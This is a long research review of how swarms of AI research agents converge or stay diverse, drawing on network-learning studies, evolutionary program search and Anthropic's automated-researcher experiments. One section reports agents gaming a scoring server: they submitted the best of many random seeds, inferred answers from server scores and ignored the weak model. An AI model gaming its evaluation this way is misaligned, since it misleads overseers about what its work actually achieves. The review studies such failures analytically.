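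Discoveries spread faster when agents copy the best performer than when they copy the most common solution. If agents copy the best performer, a whole dense network can adopt one moderately good discovery within a few rounds. If they copy the most common solution, a new discovery starts out rare, so most agents keep working from their current solutions, and a dense network helps the discovery to spread at all. On landscapes with many peaks, copying the most common solution among three other agents gave better final results than copying the best, in every network. On a landscape with a single peak, agents found the peak under both rules, but found it faster when they copied the best.

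Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately likely to copy an answer that at least two of their three neighbours shared, so Barkoczi and Galesic suspect that they were following the most common solution. They can't be sure, because nobody recorded the rules the participants actually used. This result also doesn't show that herding is harmless, because the simulated agents adopted a popular solution only after checking that it scored better. The song-choosing agents that Hashemi and colleagues studied had no score to check.

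Agents in a swarm are following the best performer when they begin each experiment from the top result on a shared leaderboard. Sparse networks should help in this case, and the closest human experiment supports that prediction. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) recruited 180 people trained in statistics to build predictive models. In one task, participants chose which of 14 variables to include, which gives 16,384 possible models. Over 15 rounds, each participant could add a variable, remove one, or copy somebody else's model.

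In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem from identical starting points, with a different problem each time. Members of the fully connected group saw the four best scores in the whole group, while members of the sparse group saw the scores of four fixed neighbours, so everyone had the same amount of information to read. After the first round, the fully connected groups' solutions were 69% better on average, because 64% of their members had immediately copied the best model available. By the end, the sparse group had found a better solution in all eight trials, by 20% on average. Only sparse groups reached the best possible model, which they did in four trials.

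People in the two conditions spent the same share of their turns exploring, but the sparse groups explored from more varied starting points, so they tried 36% more distinct models. This suggests that counting how often agents try something new is a poor check on diversity, since they can explore constantly and still stay near one early success.

The experiment pushed people towards greedy behaviour because the software put them back on their previous model whenever a change lowered their score, so nobody could accept a temporary loss on the way to something better. Brackbill and Centola say that studies which relaxed such restrictions got conflicting results, although Brackbill and Centola's simulations showed the same pattern when people sometimes moved to worse solutions at random. In an earlier experiment, *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008)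 found that people who could see their neighbours' guesses and scores tended to converge on one solution even when another was equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues read those results as also suggesting that sparse networks do better on harder searches.

Researchers can also help one another without copying one another's solutions. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated groups of 16 agents whose differing skills determined which nearby improvements they could see. An agent could copy the best solution among its neighbours, or keep its own and ask its neighbours what improvements they saw to it. On rugged landscapes, fully connected groups that only copied found worse top solutions than the same agents working alone, although copying raised the average. A sparse network was better when agents mostly copied, and a fully connected one was better when they mostly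 asked for suggestions. Akçakır and colleagues therefore recommend collaborating first and copying later, in a well-connected group.

That is attractive for a research swarm, where agents could comment on each other's plans long before they share a leaderboard. But the benefit depends on the agents having different skills. In the model, a neighbour with the same skill sees the same improvements and has nothing to add. Copies of one language model with the same instructions may also have little to add to each other's plans.

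### Mavericks and followers

A community can change how its members react to one another's results instead of changing who sees them. In 2009 Weisberg and Muldoon placed simulated scientists on a landscape where each location is a research approach and its height is the importance of what scientists would learn from it. Followers prefer approaches that have already worked well for others, while mavericks avoid any that others have tried. In the simulations, groups of followers made poor progress, mavericks did well, and adding some mavericks to a group of followers improved the results.

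Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson disputed Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusion in 2015, attributing it to errors in the work. They argued that deliberately seeking out new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown any benefit from dividing scientists into types. They also generalised the model to more complex landscapes and concluded that it was doubtful whether learning from others helped there at all.

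Thoma objected in the same year that the original model doesn't support a mixture either, because its results imply that every scientist should be a maverick. Thoma thought this came from implausible assumptions and built an alternative model. In it, some scientists look for approaches very different from existing work, while others look for ones close to existing work without repeating it. A mixture of the two had an advantage as long as scientists were flexible enough to change topic and knew enough about work unlike their own. AI agents probably meet these conditions more easily than people, since they can read a shared record quickly and have no careers tied to one speciality.

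In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2017) extended Weisberg and Muldoon's model and found that social learning and a mixture of search strategies helped only when the problems were hard enough.

Mavericks have another weakness that these landscape models don't show. In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, one visit to an approach reveals exactly how good it is, so avoiding approaches that others have tried saves effort. Real experiments can fail because of bad luck or a bug. In the example with the 55% method, a group of strict mavericks would permanently abandon the method after one disappointing test, which is the failure Zollman was trying to prevent. A swarm needs some agents that retest apparently failed ideas as well as some that look for new ones. Asaria and colleagues, who assign maverick roles to some of their AI researchers, point out that the modellers argued over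 which mixture suits which problem without being able to test it empirically.

### Whether language models fit the assumptions

Zollman's scientists start with beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the chance that all four scientists in a group start by favouring the old method is only one in sixteen. Four copies of a language model might all give the new method a 0.4 chance of being better. Then none of them would test it, so the network would make no difference. Isolating newcomers, as a system called Station does, would not help either.

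The calculation for separate groups also assumes that they fail independently. In the example, three groups lost the better method 1.8% of the time. Suppose that in one case out of ten, all three make the same coding mistake, which makes the method look useless. The community would then lose it almost 12% of the time, and adding more groups of the same kind would barely help. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, notes that agents that look separate may share models, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement can be weak evidence. Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each assessment before the reviewers see one another's.

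Evidence on whether the structure of the network affects language models is mixed. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) measures how strongly an agent believes a claim from the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and uses these measurements to simulate populations of up to 10,000 agents. A standard measure of network connectivity did not explain what the agents came to believe. Populations based on four of the eight models confidently adopted false claims. But another paper from the same month states the opposite conclusion in its title, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026). *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other. Changing the network didn't change how much the models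 cooperated, although it typically does with people.

None of these results settles what would happen in a research swarm. In Zollman's model, the network matters because scientists who abandon a method stop producing evidence about it. Agents that only exchange opinions or play a fixed game don't produce such evidence, so the network could be irrelevant to them and still matter a great deal to agents that run experiments. The false beliefs are more worrying, because they suggest that the way a model responds to others' claims can mislead a population however its members are connected. Törnberg treats theories of human groups as only a starting point for AI, and proposes giving matched populations of agents the same work under different rules. To test for the Zollman effect this way, researchers would run the same swarm several times with full sharing and several times with a sparse network,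 on problems where they already know which method is better.

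## Separate populations in evolutionary program search

Evolutionary algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions by repeatedly selecting good ones and altering them. Their designers have struggled with early convergence for decades. In recent versions, the candidates are computer programs and a language model alters them. These systems score each new program by measurement, which makes them closer to research than systems whose agents only exchange opinions.

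Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced an influential system of this kind, FunSearch. It keeps a store of scored programs and repeats four steps:

1. Pick two programs from the store, favouring those with high scores.
2. Show them to a language model as versions 0 and 1, with the better one second, and ask for version 2.
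3. Run the new program and score it.
4. Add it to the store if it works.

One target was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line, in a grid three points wide in every dimension. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs reached that size.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from one short function to whole files of code. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method requires.

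In both systems, a fixed rule, not an agent, selects which earlier programs are shown to the model, mostly by score. Anthropic researchers have remarked that evolutionary search does not use training logs. But a research swarm must also choose which earlier result to build on next.

### How fast one lineage takes over

Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991) calculates the "takeover time" of several selection rules, which is the number of generations a rule needs to fill a population with copies of its best member if no new variants appear. One common rule, tournament selection with two entrants, draws two programs at random, copies the better one into the next generation, and repeats until that generation is full.

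An inferior program wins a place only if both entrants are inferior. So if Q is the share of the population that isn't the best program, the share in the next generation is Q². With one copy of the best program among 100, Q starts at 0.99. The best program's share reaches 2% after one generation, 15% after four, 47% after six and more than 99% after nine. For a population of *n*, the takeover time is approximately

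t = (1/ln 2)(ln n + ln ln n)

which gives 8.8 generations for *n* = 100. A much larger population buys little extra time, since 10,000 programs need only 16.5 generations. Ten programs need 4.5. So if ten agents each began their next experiment from the better of two randomly chosen recipes, they would probably all be working on descendants of one recipe within about five rounds.

Tournaments with four entrants halve the takeover time of tournaments with two. Goldberg and Deb also analysed Genitor, a system that adds one new member at a time and always discards the worst. With Genitor's strongest preference for good parents, the leader takes over a population of 100 programs after about 230 additions, compared with about 900 under two-entrant tournaments. Takeover is fastest, needing only one round, when every experiment starts from one shared champion, the best result so far.

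The formula leaves out variation and luck. A language model changes every program it copies, so in practice takeover means that all the programs share an ancestor, not that they are identical. The best program can also disappear through bad luck, because in a population of 100 it has a 13% chance of not being drawn for any of a generation's tournaments.

### Islands and migration

One remedy is to split the population into islands and select each island's parents only from its own members. A leading program can then take over its own island but not the others. Occasional migration copies good programs between islands, so discoveries still spread eventually. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes islands with optional migration as a feature of many current systems.

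The benefit depends on how rare migration is. Suppose ten islands of 100 programs form a ring, and each periodically sends its best program to both neighbours. With migration every 50 generations, a new leader takes five migrations to reach the farthest island and roughly 210 to 260 generations to fill all ten. The distant islands have most of that time to find a better program. With migration every generation, the leader fills all ten islands in only about 14 generations, five to reach the farthest island and nine to fill it. A single population of 1,000 would take about 13, so the islands effectively act as one population.

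FunSearch replaces ordinary migration with resets. Every four hours it ranks the islands by their best programs and erases the weaker half. It then restarts each of these from the top program of a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare the islands to separate experiments, with each reset ending those that are stuck and giving the promising ones more time.

The resets also copy the leading island's program to other islands. If one of ten islands is ahead and its descendants stay ahead, it is one of five survivors at the first reset. Each of the five erased islands then has a one-in-five chance of restarting from its program, and on average one does. The leader's lineage therefore doubles on average at each reset until it holds at least half the islands, and the next reset erases every other lineage. This takes an average of four resets, or 16 hours.

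The copied islands evolve separately afterwards, so they may diverge. But ideas that existed only on the erased islands are lost, and the rule doesn't allow extra time for approaches that start slowly.

Designers can make the exchange between islands less disruptive. *FunFuzz* (2026), which looks for software faults, extends FunSearch's design by sharing material between strong and weak islands without discarding the weak islands' progress. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves methods for ranking search results, sends top programs only to adjacent islands and doesn't let the same program migrate twice.

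Isolating the islands does not remove a prior they share, and FunSearch's islands all start from the same program and use the same language model. *CUCo* (2026), a system for optimising computation and communication together, starts each island from a deliberately different version of the program. This seems an easy improvement, although a language model still writes all the versions.

### Grids of traits and shared rewards

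While islands separate programs by ancestry, MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, separates them by traits. The designer chooses a few traits and divides each into ranges to form a grid. The algorithm picks a program from the grid at random, alters it, measures the new program's traits and score, and assigns it to the matching cell. If the cell already contains a program, the algorithm keeps the better of the two.

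A program therefore competes only with others of its kind, and even a very strong leader can't remove a weak program from another cell. In a research swarm, one trait might be the amount of training data and another the source of the labels. The best recipe that uses little data and self-made labels would then keep its place even if it scored 20 points below the leader. This approach, called quality-diversity search, looks for the best solution of each kind.

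Novikov and colleagues say only that AlphaEvolve's store was inspired by both MAP-Elites and islands. In *RankEvolve*, each island has its own grid, which sorts programs by code length and by edit distance from the rest of the population. Edit distance measures how many changes separate two texts.

A computer can measure both traits easily, but neither is a good indicator of the idea behind a program. Two programs of different lengths may use the same algorithm. A new algorithm may also fall in an occupied cell and lose to the program already there because nobody has tuned it yet. The grid preserves variety only in the traits its designer chose. In the Athanor campaign, a grid sorted by training method and training length could have filled with recipes built on the same data collection.

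FunSearch partly avoids this choice. Within each island, it groups programs by their scores on each test input, picks a group, and then picks a program from it. A program that does well on small problems thus stays separate from one that does well on large problems, even if their average scores are equal. However, FunSearch is more likely to pick high-scoring groups, and if a task has only one test score, it can group programs only by that score.

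Fitness sharing, for which *TurboEvolve* (2026) cites 1987 work by Goldberg and colleagues, changes the reward instead. It divides a program's score by the number of programs close to it, usually counting near neighbours more than distant ones. Suppose ten programs are divided between a method that scores 60 and one that scores 15. The rewards balance when eight use the first and two use the second, because 60/8 and 15/2 are both 7.5. Most programs use the better method, but the rewards don't favour abandoning the other completely.

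The balance between methods depends on which score counts as zero. If two methods score 60 and 50, sharing based on those scores would divide the programs almost evenly. But if the model scored 45 before any training, the gains are 15 and 5, and sharing based on gains would give the first method three times as many programs as the second. The designer also has to decide which programs count as close, which is the same problem as choosing the similarities for a Vendi score.

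### What happens without separation

*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) reports one of the clearer results in favour of islands, using ablations (experiments that remove one component of a system). Its system creates new input variables for predictive models, and each island specialises in a family of transformations. Merging all the islands into one pool hurt performance more than any other change, which the paper attributes to the search collapsing onto a few dominant patterns. Migrating at fixed intervals was worse than waiting until an island had stopped improving, and choosing the source island at random was worse still.

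*Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) found almost the opposite on one task. Results kept improving as the system combined programs from different islands more often, from never up to half the time, the highest rate tried. But the system also grouped programs within each island, and removing the groups made results much worse, so heavy mixing may be safe when something else preserves variety.

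The best-known systems offer less evidence about separate populations. Novikov and colleagues found that stronger language models and evolution both improved AlphaEvolve's results, but they did not test the islands or the grid separately. They also report that optimising for several measures often improves the one that matters, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the language model more varied examples. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system with islands, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems, but the two systems differ in too many ways for this to show how much the islands contributed.

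*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) used one central population instead of islands. Eight workers, each with its own GPU, drew programs from it as they worked on machine-learning competitions. The selection rule strongly favours the highest-ranked programs. In a population of 100, the top ten would receive about 47% of the picks and the bottom half less than 2%.

After 24 hours, the system ranked on average at the 71.8th percentile of the human leaderboards, compared with the 64.0th for a version whose workers always started from scratch, with no access to earlier results. After 72 hours, the figures were 76.0 and 65.2. The isolated workers improved quickly at first, then levelled off at about the same rank as a single worker that could build on its own results. This is a good argument against complete isolation, but the comparison did not include islands with rare migration.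 Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit the eight-worker system's advantage to a more diverse population, but the comparison measures only performance.

Their most useful result for a swarm may be about programs that lead only because they were scored wrongly. In the full system, separate software scored every program on the same hidden data. When agents scored their own work instead, the average rank after 72 hours fell from 76.0 to 56.3, a larger loss than removing evolution caused. In some cases a bug produced a perfect score, and the faulty program then ruined all later progress. Reliable scoring prevents this damage, while a diversity mechanism might limit it by keeping other lineages alive.

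### Agents that choose what to build on

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a research swarm because its agents choose which earlier work to use. Four agents have separate workspaces and share a folder of past attempts, notes and reusable procedures. If an agent stops improving, the software prompts it to consider a new direction. One task was to make a short program run in as few processor cycles as possible. The previous record was 1,363 cycles. A single agent reached 1,350, and four agents reached 1,103.

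A single agent that couldn't write notes or procedures reached only 1,601 cycles. Four sharing agents also beat the best of four separate runs on all three tasks in the ablation. This favours sharing, but the sharing agents may have done more work. They made 596 attempts on the cycle-reduction task, while the single agent made 56, so four separate runs of that length would have made only 224 in total. Qu and colleagues did not test the prompts to change direction, CORAL's main defence against getting stuck.

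Qu and colleagues did measure diversity directly, though crudely. They took keywords from the titles of the agents' attempts and calculated what share of each pair's combined keywords both agents had used. The average was 0.43 on the cycle-reduction task and 0.31 on a shape-packing puzzle. They conclude that more than half of each agent's vocabulary was unique, but 0.43 doesn't support this, because two agents with 100 keywords each would share about 60 of them. Titles are also weak evidence, since agents can relabel one technique, as in *ResearchGym*.

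No agent clearly dominated the cycle-reduction run. The four agents set 14, 15, 10 and 15 records, although one held the lead for 45% of the time. Two-thirds of the records started from another agent's work, and all four agents eventually reached 1,103 cycles. These figures don't show whether the agents were still pursuing different approaches by the end.

### Diversity without a central store

Most of these systems have a central store, so their designers can enforce islands or grids by controlling what it returns. *Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Hart, Steyven and Paechter, 2018) replaces the central store with a separate MAP-Elites grid for each of 200 simulated robots.

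The robots collected red and blue tokens in a circular arena. Each grid had 15 ranges for how far a robot travelled from its starting point and 15 for the ratio of red to blue tokens it collected, making 225 cells. Each robot broadcast its grid to any others within range. At the end of each generation, each robot picked a random controller from the grids it had received, altered it slightly and tried it out. In the comparison method, robots broadcast only their current controller, and receivers favoured controllers that had collected more tokens.

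After 1,000 generations, the comparison swarms showed a median of 69 distinct behaviours, most of them clustered in the middle of the grid. Among swarms that shared grids, the version that picked one received grid at random showed 87, and the versions that merged all the received grids showed 91 to 94. More sharing produced more diversity, the reverse of the result in Brackbill and Centola's experiment.

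The difference probably comes from what the robots share. People in Brackbill and Centola's fully connected groups copied the top models, whereas Hart and colleagues' robots received the best controller of each kind and picked among them without regard to score. A swarm could similarly replace its leaderboard with a table of the best result from each line of inquiry and ask agents to choose a row at random, since the table would do little good if every agent chose the highest-scoring row.

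The comparison is somewhat biased towards the grids, because Hart and colleagues counted distinct behaviours using the same traits that the method was designed to vary. They acknowledge that the designer must know in advance which traits could be useful. They also hoped that a varied swarm would cope better when its surroundings changed, but this experiment did not test that.

### The cost of weak niches

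Many of the robots' unusual behaviours collected few tokens. A robot that stays in one place and picks up only red tokens can't collect as many as one that roams and takes everything. Hart and colleagues note that MAP-Elites divides its budget across many cells, so each cell may end up with a worse solution than a narrower search would find.

This was practical because their robots made up to 200,000 trials per run. A research swarm makes far fewer. CORAL's 596 attempts, spread evenly over a grid of 225 cells, would allow fewer than three per cell, which is too few to test any method fairly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent working on one experiment at a time can test one to 20 candidates a day on demanding tasks. Even at the top of that range, eight such agents would need more than a day to visit every cell once. A swarm would need a much coarser grid, with perhaps five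 or ten lines of inquiry, and a rule for closing those that had clearly failed.

Variety in the code does not guarantee variety in the ideas either. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analysed 121 runs of 100 steps each from four open systems. The winning program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, and most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to it. Some of this is unavoidable in exploration, but much of the work was repetitive. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier.

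The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although structural changes were more likely to improve the score. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 unfinished programs from the middle of runs and tuned their settings with a standard optimisation method, using 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 cases, the result matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Swarms could leave this tuning to ordinary software and use more of their agents' experiments to test different approaches.

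## Anthropic's nine parallel researchers: assigning different starting directions

Islands and grids keep programs apart for a whole run. A simpler approach is to give each agent a different starting direction and not intervene after that. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues compared a team of nine agents that each had their own starting direction with a team of nine that were given none. All the agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

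### The task and the score

Both teams worked on weak-to-strong supervision, training a capable model using only labels from a less capable one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base, which the Athanor agents also trained. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

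The score was performance gap recovered, or PGR. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the formula as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the weak model's performance, "student" is the strong model's performance after training without correct labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance after training with correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than the weak model, and a negative PGR means that it does worse.

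Each agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that did not contain the correct labels. No planner assigned experiments to the agents. They posted findings to a shared forum, exchanged code through shared storage, and sent predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which reached 0.23. The agent team with assigned directions reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent methods while the humans only tuned known ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts, which made the test data part of their search.

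The results also carried over only partly to other problems. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the experiment, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics dataset and 0.47 on a coding one. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

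### What the directions did

The directions were deliberately vague. One agent's prompt suggested using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another's suggested changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents chose their own experiments from there. Because these directions suggest what to try, they probably make the agents' work differ more than assigning each agent a different persona would.

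Claude sorted the ideas into eleven families: self-training, ensembles (combinations of several models), distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curriculum, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other". Wen and colleagues tracked how varied the ideas were by measuring the entropy of their distribution across these families.

The undirected team quickly concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, and the entropy of its ideas collapsed. The directed team remained spread out, improved faster and finished higher, with a PGR of 0.97. Anthropic puts the undirected team's final PGR at almost triple the human baseline, or a little under 0.69, so that team left about a third of the gap unrecovered.

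The undirected agents could read one another's findings, so either herding or a shared prior might explain their convergence. Earlier development work points to the shared prior. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, that pool was also heavily skewed towards directions such as self-training. No agent had run an experiment on those ideas, so there was no successful teammate to follow.

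Several directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail also succeeded, so they would have missed some good methods if they had tried only the ones they believed in. They describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One, at 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the similarities that the strong model found between examples. Another, at 0.68, trained first on the labels that the weak model was most confident about and then on all of them. The weakest of the five scored more than double the human baseline.

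### How far one pair of teams can be trusted

The main weakness of this evidence is that it compares one team with one other team. *Fork-and-Flush* found that identical set-ups can end at very different scores, so luck could explain part of a gap of about 0.3. Wen and colleagues put confidence bands around the entropy curves, but they calculated these by resampling the agents within each team. Agents that read the same forum are not independent, and the bands don't measure how differently another team with the same set-up would have behaved.

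The directions may also have helped by giving the agents information, since a list of nine topics that researchers consider worth trying is useful even if nobody divides it up. A third team whose agents all saw the full list, with no assignments, would show how much of the benefit came from that information and how much from spreading the agents out.

The entropy measure can fall late in a run simply because some agents have stopped. Its maximum is 3.17 bits with nine active agents but only 2.32 with five. Wen and colleagues limit this effect by leaving out late steps with fewer than five active agents.

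A more serious problem is that Claude gave each idea only one label, while the best ideas combined several approaches. The method that scored 0.93 looked inside the strong model for signs of which labels to trust, weighted the training examples by confidence, adjusted the model with an evolutionary search, and averaged the results of 16 training runs. It could belong to at least four of the eleven families. If several agents built similar combinations and Claude labelled each one by a different component, entropy would stay high even though the agents' work had converged. People could check a sample of the labels to see how often this happened.

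### Why not give agents finished ideas?

During development, Wen and colleagues found that teams given specific ideas from Claude's pool did much worse than teams given vague directions. One reason was the skew in the pool, which further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced but did not remove. The other was that many ideas that sounded well-founded failed in practice, and agents committed to them wasted computing time after the first bad signs, when they would otherwise have switched to something else.

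The agents also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding, small tests and full training than when they had no workflow. An agent following the sequence would take an idea that rested on an untested assumption through to a full training run, while agents without a workflow often checked the assumption first with a small experiment. Wen and colleagues describe these findings as consistent patterns across many development runs, but they did not confirm them at full scale.

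They also considered evolutionary selection, which can keep a team diverse by giving extra weight to directions that few agents have explored, even if those directions score badly. They object that selection depends only on an idea's score. If a promising method gets a terrible result because its training became unstable, the whole direction might be dropped. An agent that reads the training log can see the cause, change a setting and run the method again. Careful diagnosis can therefore prevent some of the losses in Zollman's model without forcing any agent to keep working on a method that does not work.

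The directed team stayed diverse without hiding findings from its agents. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings: keyword search, a search service run by another agent, and a full copy of every finding in each agent's sandbox. The full copy performed best because agents could find results by browsing that they would not have known to look for. In models like Zollman's, that much sharing makes a group more likely to settle early. The different starting points may have offset this risk, but Wen and colleagues did not report how each method affected diversity.

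### Many methods, one scoring server

Assigning directions did not stop the agents from gaming the score. Some retrained the same method with many random seeds (numbers that determine the random elements of a training run) and submitted the highest-scoring result. Others used the server's scores to work out individual answers. On the mathematics dataset, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries.

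Variety didn't help because it applied only to the training methods. The nine agents were copies of the same model trying to raise the same score, and an agent could benefit from exploiting a flaw in how the server calculated that score whatever method it had started from. For example, an agent could run a method with many random seeds and keep the best result. If repeated runs typically vary by 0.03, the best of 20 will score about 0.06 above the method's true average, whether the method is data filtering or self-training. All nine agents could do this while the entropy of their methods stayed at its maximum. A shared forum could also spread such tricks as easily as it spread discoveries.

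Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and returned to the same tricks. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely separate datasets, which catches methods that work only on the server's data, no matter how varied the team that produced them.

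### A follow-up where the differences faded

Anthropic published a larger study in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, whose results are less favourable to assigned directions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten faults in small language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard, and every team began by surveying the research literature.

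The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. Thirty runs that each started from one of these ideas did about as well as 30 runs whose agents chose their own direction. All the agents had read about earlier human work in the survey, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. Every agent in a team started from the same idea, so the comparison doesn't test diversity either.

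A smaller experiment in the report's appendix does test it. The task was to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each. The agents got no human idea in the first kind, all five started from the same human idea in the second, and each started from a different one in the third. Claude sorted the resulting methods into eight families, and the researchers computed entropy over a sliding window of eleven methods.

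The teams with five ideas started out more varied than those with one shared idea, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5. This is equivalent to 3.7 equally common families of methods compared with 2.8. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, about the entropy of a window in which ten of the eleven methods belong to one family. The teams without human ideas finished with the highest average score, but the three averages were too close to distinguish.

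This is better evidence than the April comparison because it includes seven runs of each kind, though it covers only one fault and one small model. Several things could explain why the results differ. The August agents started from detailed proposals, and ready-made ideas had done badly in April. The agents had instructions to implement the human idea faithfully first, but to abandon it if another approach clearly did better. They started a fresh session for each new method and reread the leaderboard, so they saw the leading methods every time. The two studies also measured entropy differently. No experiment has varied these features one at a time.

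The designers had every agent read a literature survey before starting, which may have added to the convergence by giving the agents a shared prior. Anthropic says that the agents mostly converged on methods favoured in the research literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one published technique. On power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

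Some of the convergence was probably justified. On jailbreaks, the agents switched from training on example answers to training on pairs of answers once the second method began to score better. If one kind of method is best for a problem, a team has little reason to keep pursuing five directions for two days. But on most faults the agents used one kind of method throughout, so it is hard to tell whether the alternatives were worse or just got less tuning.

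Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried a rule that applied throughout a run. A judging model rated how surprising each proposal would be to a researcher who knew the literature, and agents could train only those that scored above 60 out of 100. In tests on two faults, the filtered run scored higher than the ordinary one on sycophancy and about the same on power seeking. In a separate audit that simulated conversations with users, the filtered run's winning method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

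Unlike a starting direction, this filter can't wear off. But it compares each proposal only with published work, so all five agents could pass with the same surprising idea. To keep the agents different from one another, the swarm would have to compare each proposal with the other agents' recent ones.

### What repetition costs

The April and August experiments differ on whether starting diversity improves results. A larger study of single agents helps explain when it might. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) analysed 11,000 runs, across six language models, on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions in which agents can earn medals by matching good human entries. An agent starts each run by drafting up to five solutions, and the paper measured diversity as the entropy of the model types the agents planned to train.

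Agents with more varied ideas tended to win more medals (correlation 0.57). This alone doesn't show that diversity helps, because the stronger language models had more varied ideas and also won more medals, and their general ability could explain both.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran a controlled test with one language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions, ten times each. The ordinary agent could see its earlier drafts and was prompted for different ideas at increasing levels of complexity. For the other version, the researchers replaced those requests with an instruction to come up with ideas similar to the earlier drafts. The share of competitions in which the five drafts used at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search procedure and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

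About half of that loss came from two competitions, both on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas repeatedly tried a language model called T5, ran out of time and often submitted nothing valid. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other drafts to fall back on. The other 20 competitions account for a drop of only about three or four percentage points.

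Much of the benefit of variety in this test therefore came from giving the agent other ideas to try when it couldn't carry one out. That benefit should shrink as agents get better at coding, and Audran-Reiss and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with stronger models. They expect variety to remain useful for exploring possible solutions, but their test can't measure that benefit separately. The test also compared ordinary agents with agents told to repeat themselves, so it doesn't show whether making ordinary agents more diverse would improve their results.

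Audran-Reiss and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's choices are, from 0.05 to 2, but the medal rate stayed between 44% and 46%. This is a reason to doubt that raising the temperature in a swarm of identical agents can replace giving them different starting directions, although the setting may also have affected the quality of the agents' code.

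By contrast, *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning problems and found that early convergence and focused exploration were associated with better performance, while diverse solutions were not. A comparison of six agents can't establish a cause, but the difference from MLE-bench is plausible because every problem in *FML-bench* starts from an established method with working code. An agent that concentrates on one approach is therefore less likely to finish with nothing.

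### When repeating a discovery earns nothing

Agents can also spread out without assigned directions if the task gives them a reason to. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had the same prompt and its own virtual machine. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent then decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

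Anthropic compared the free-roaming swarm with independent agents assigned to particular sections of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), or about ten flaws per million tokens. The pre-assigned agents found 21 in 6.5 million, or about three per million.

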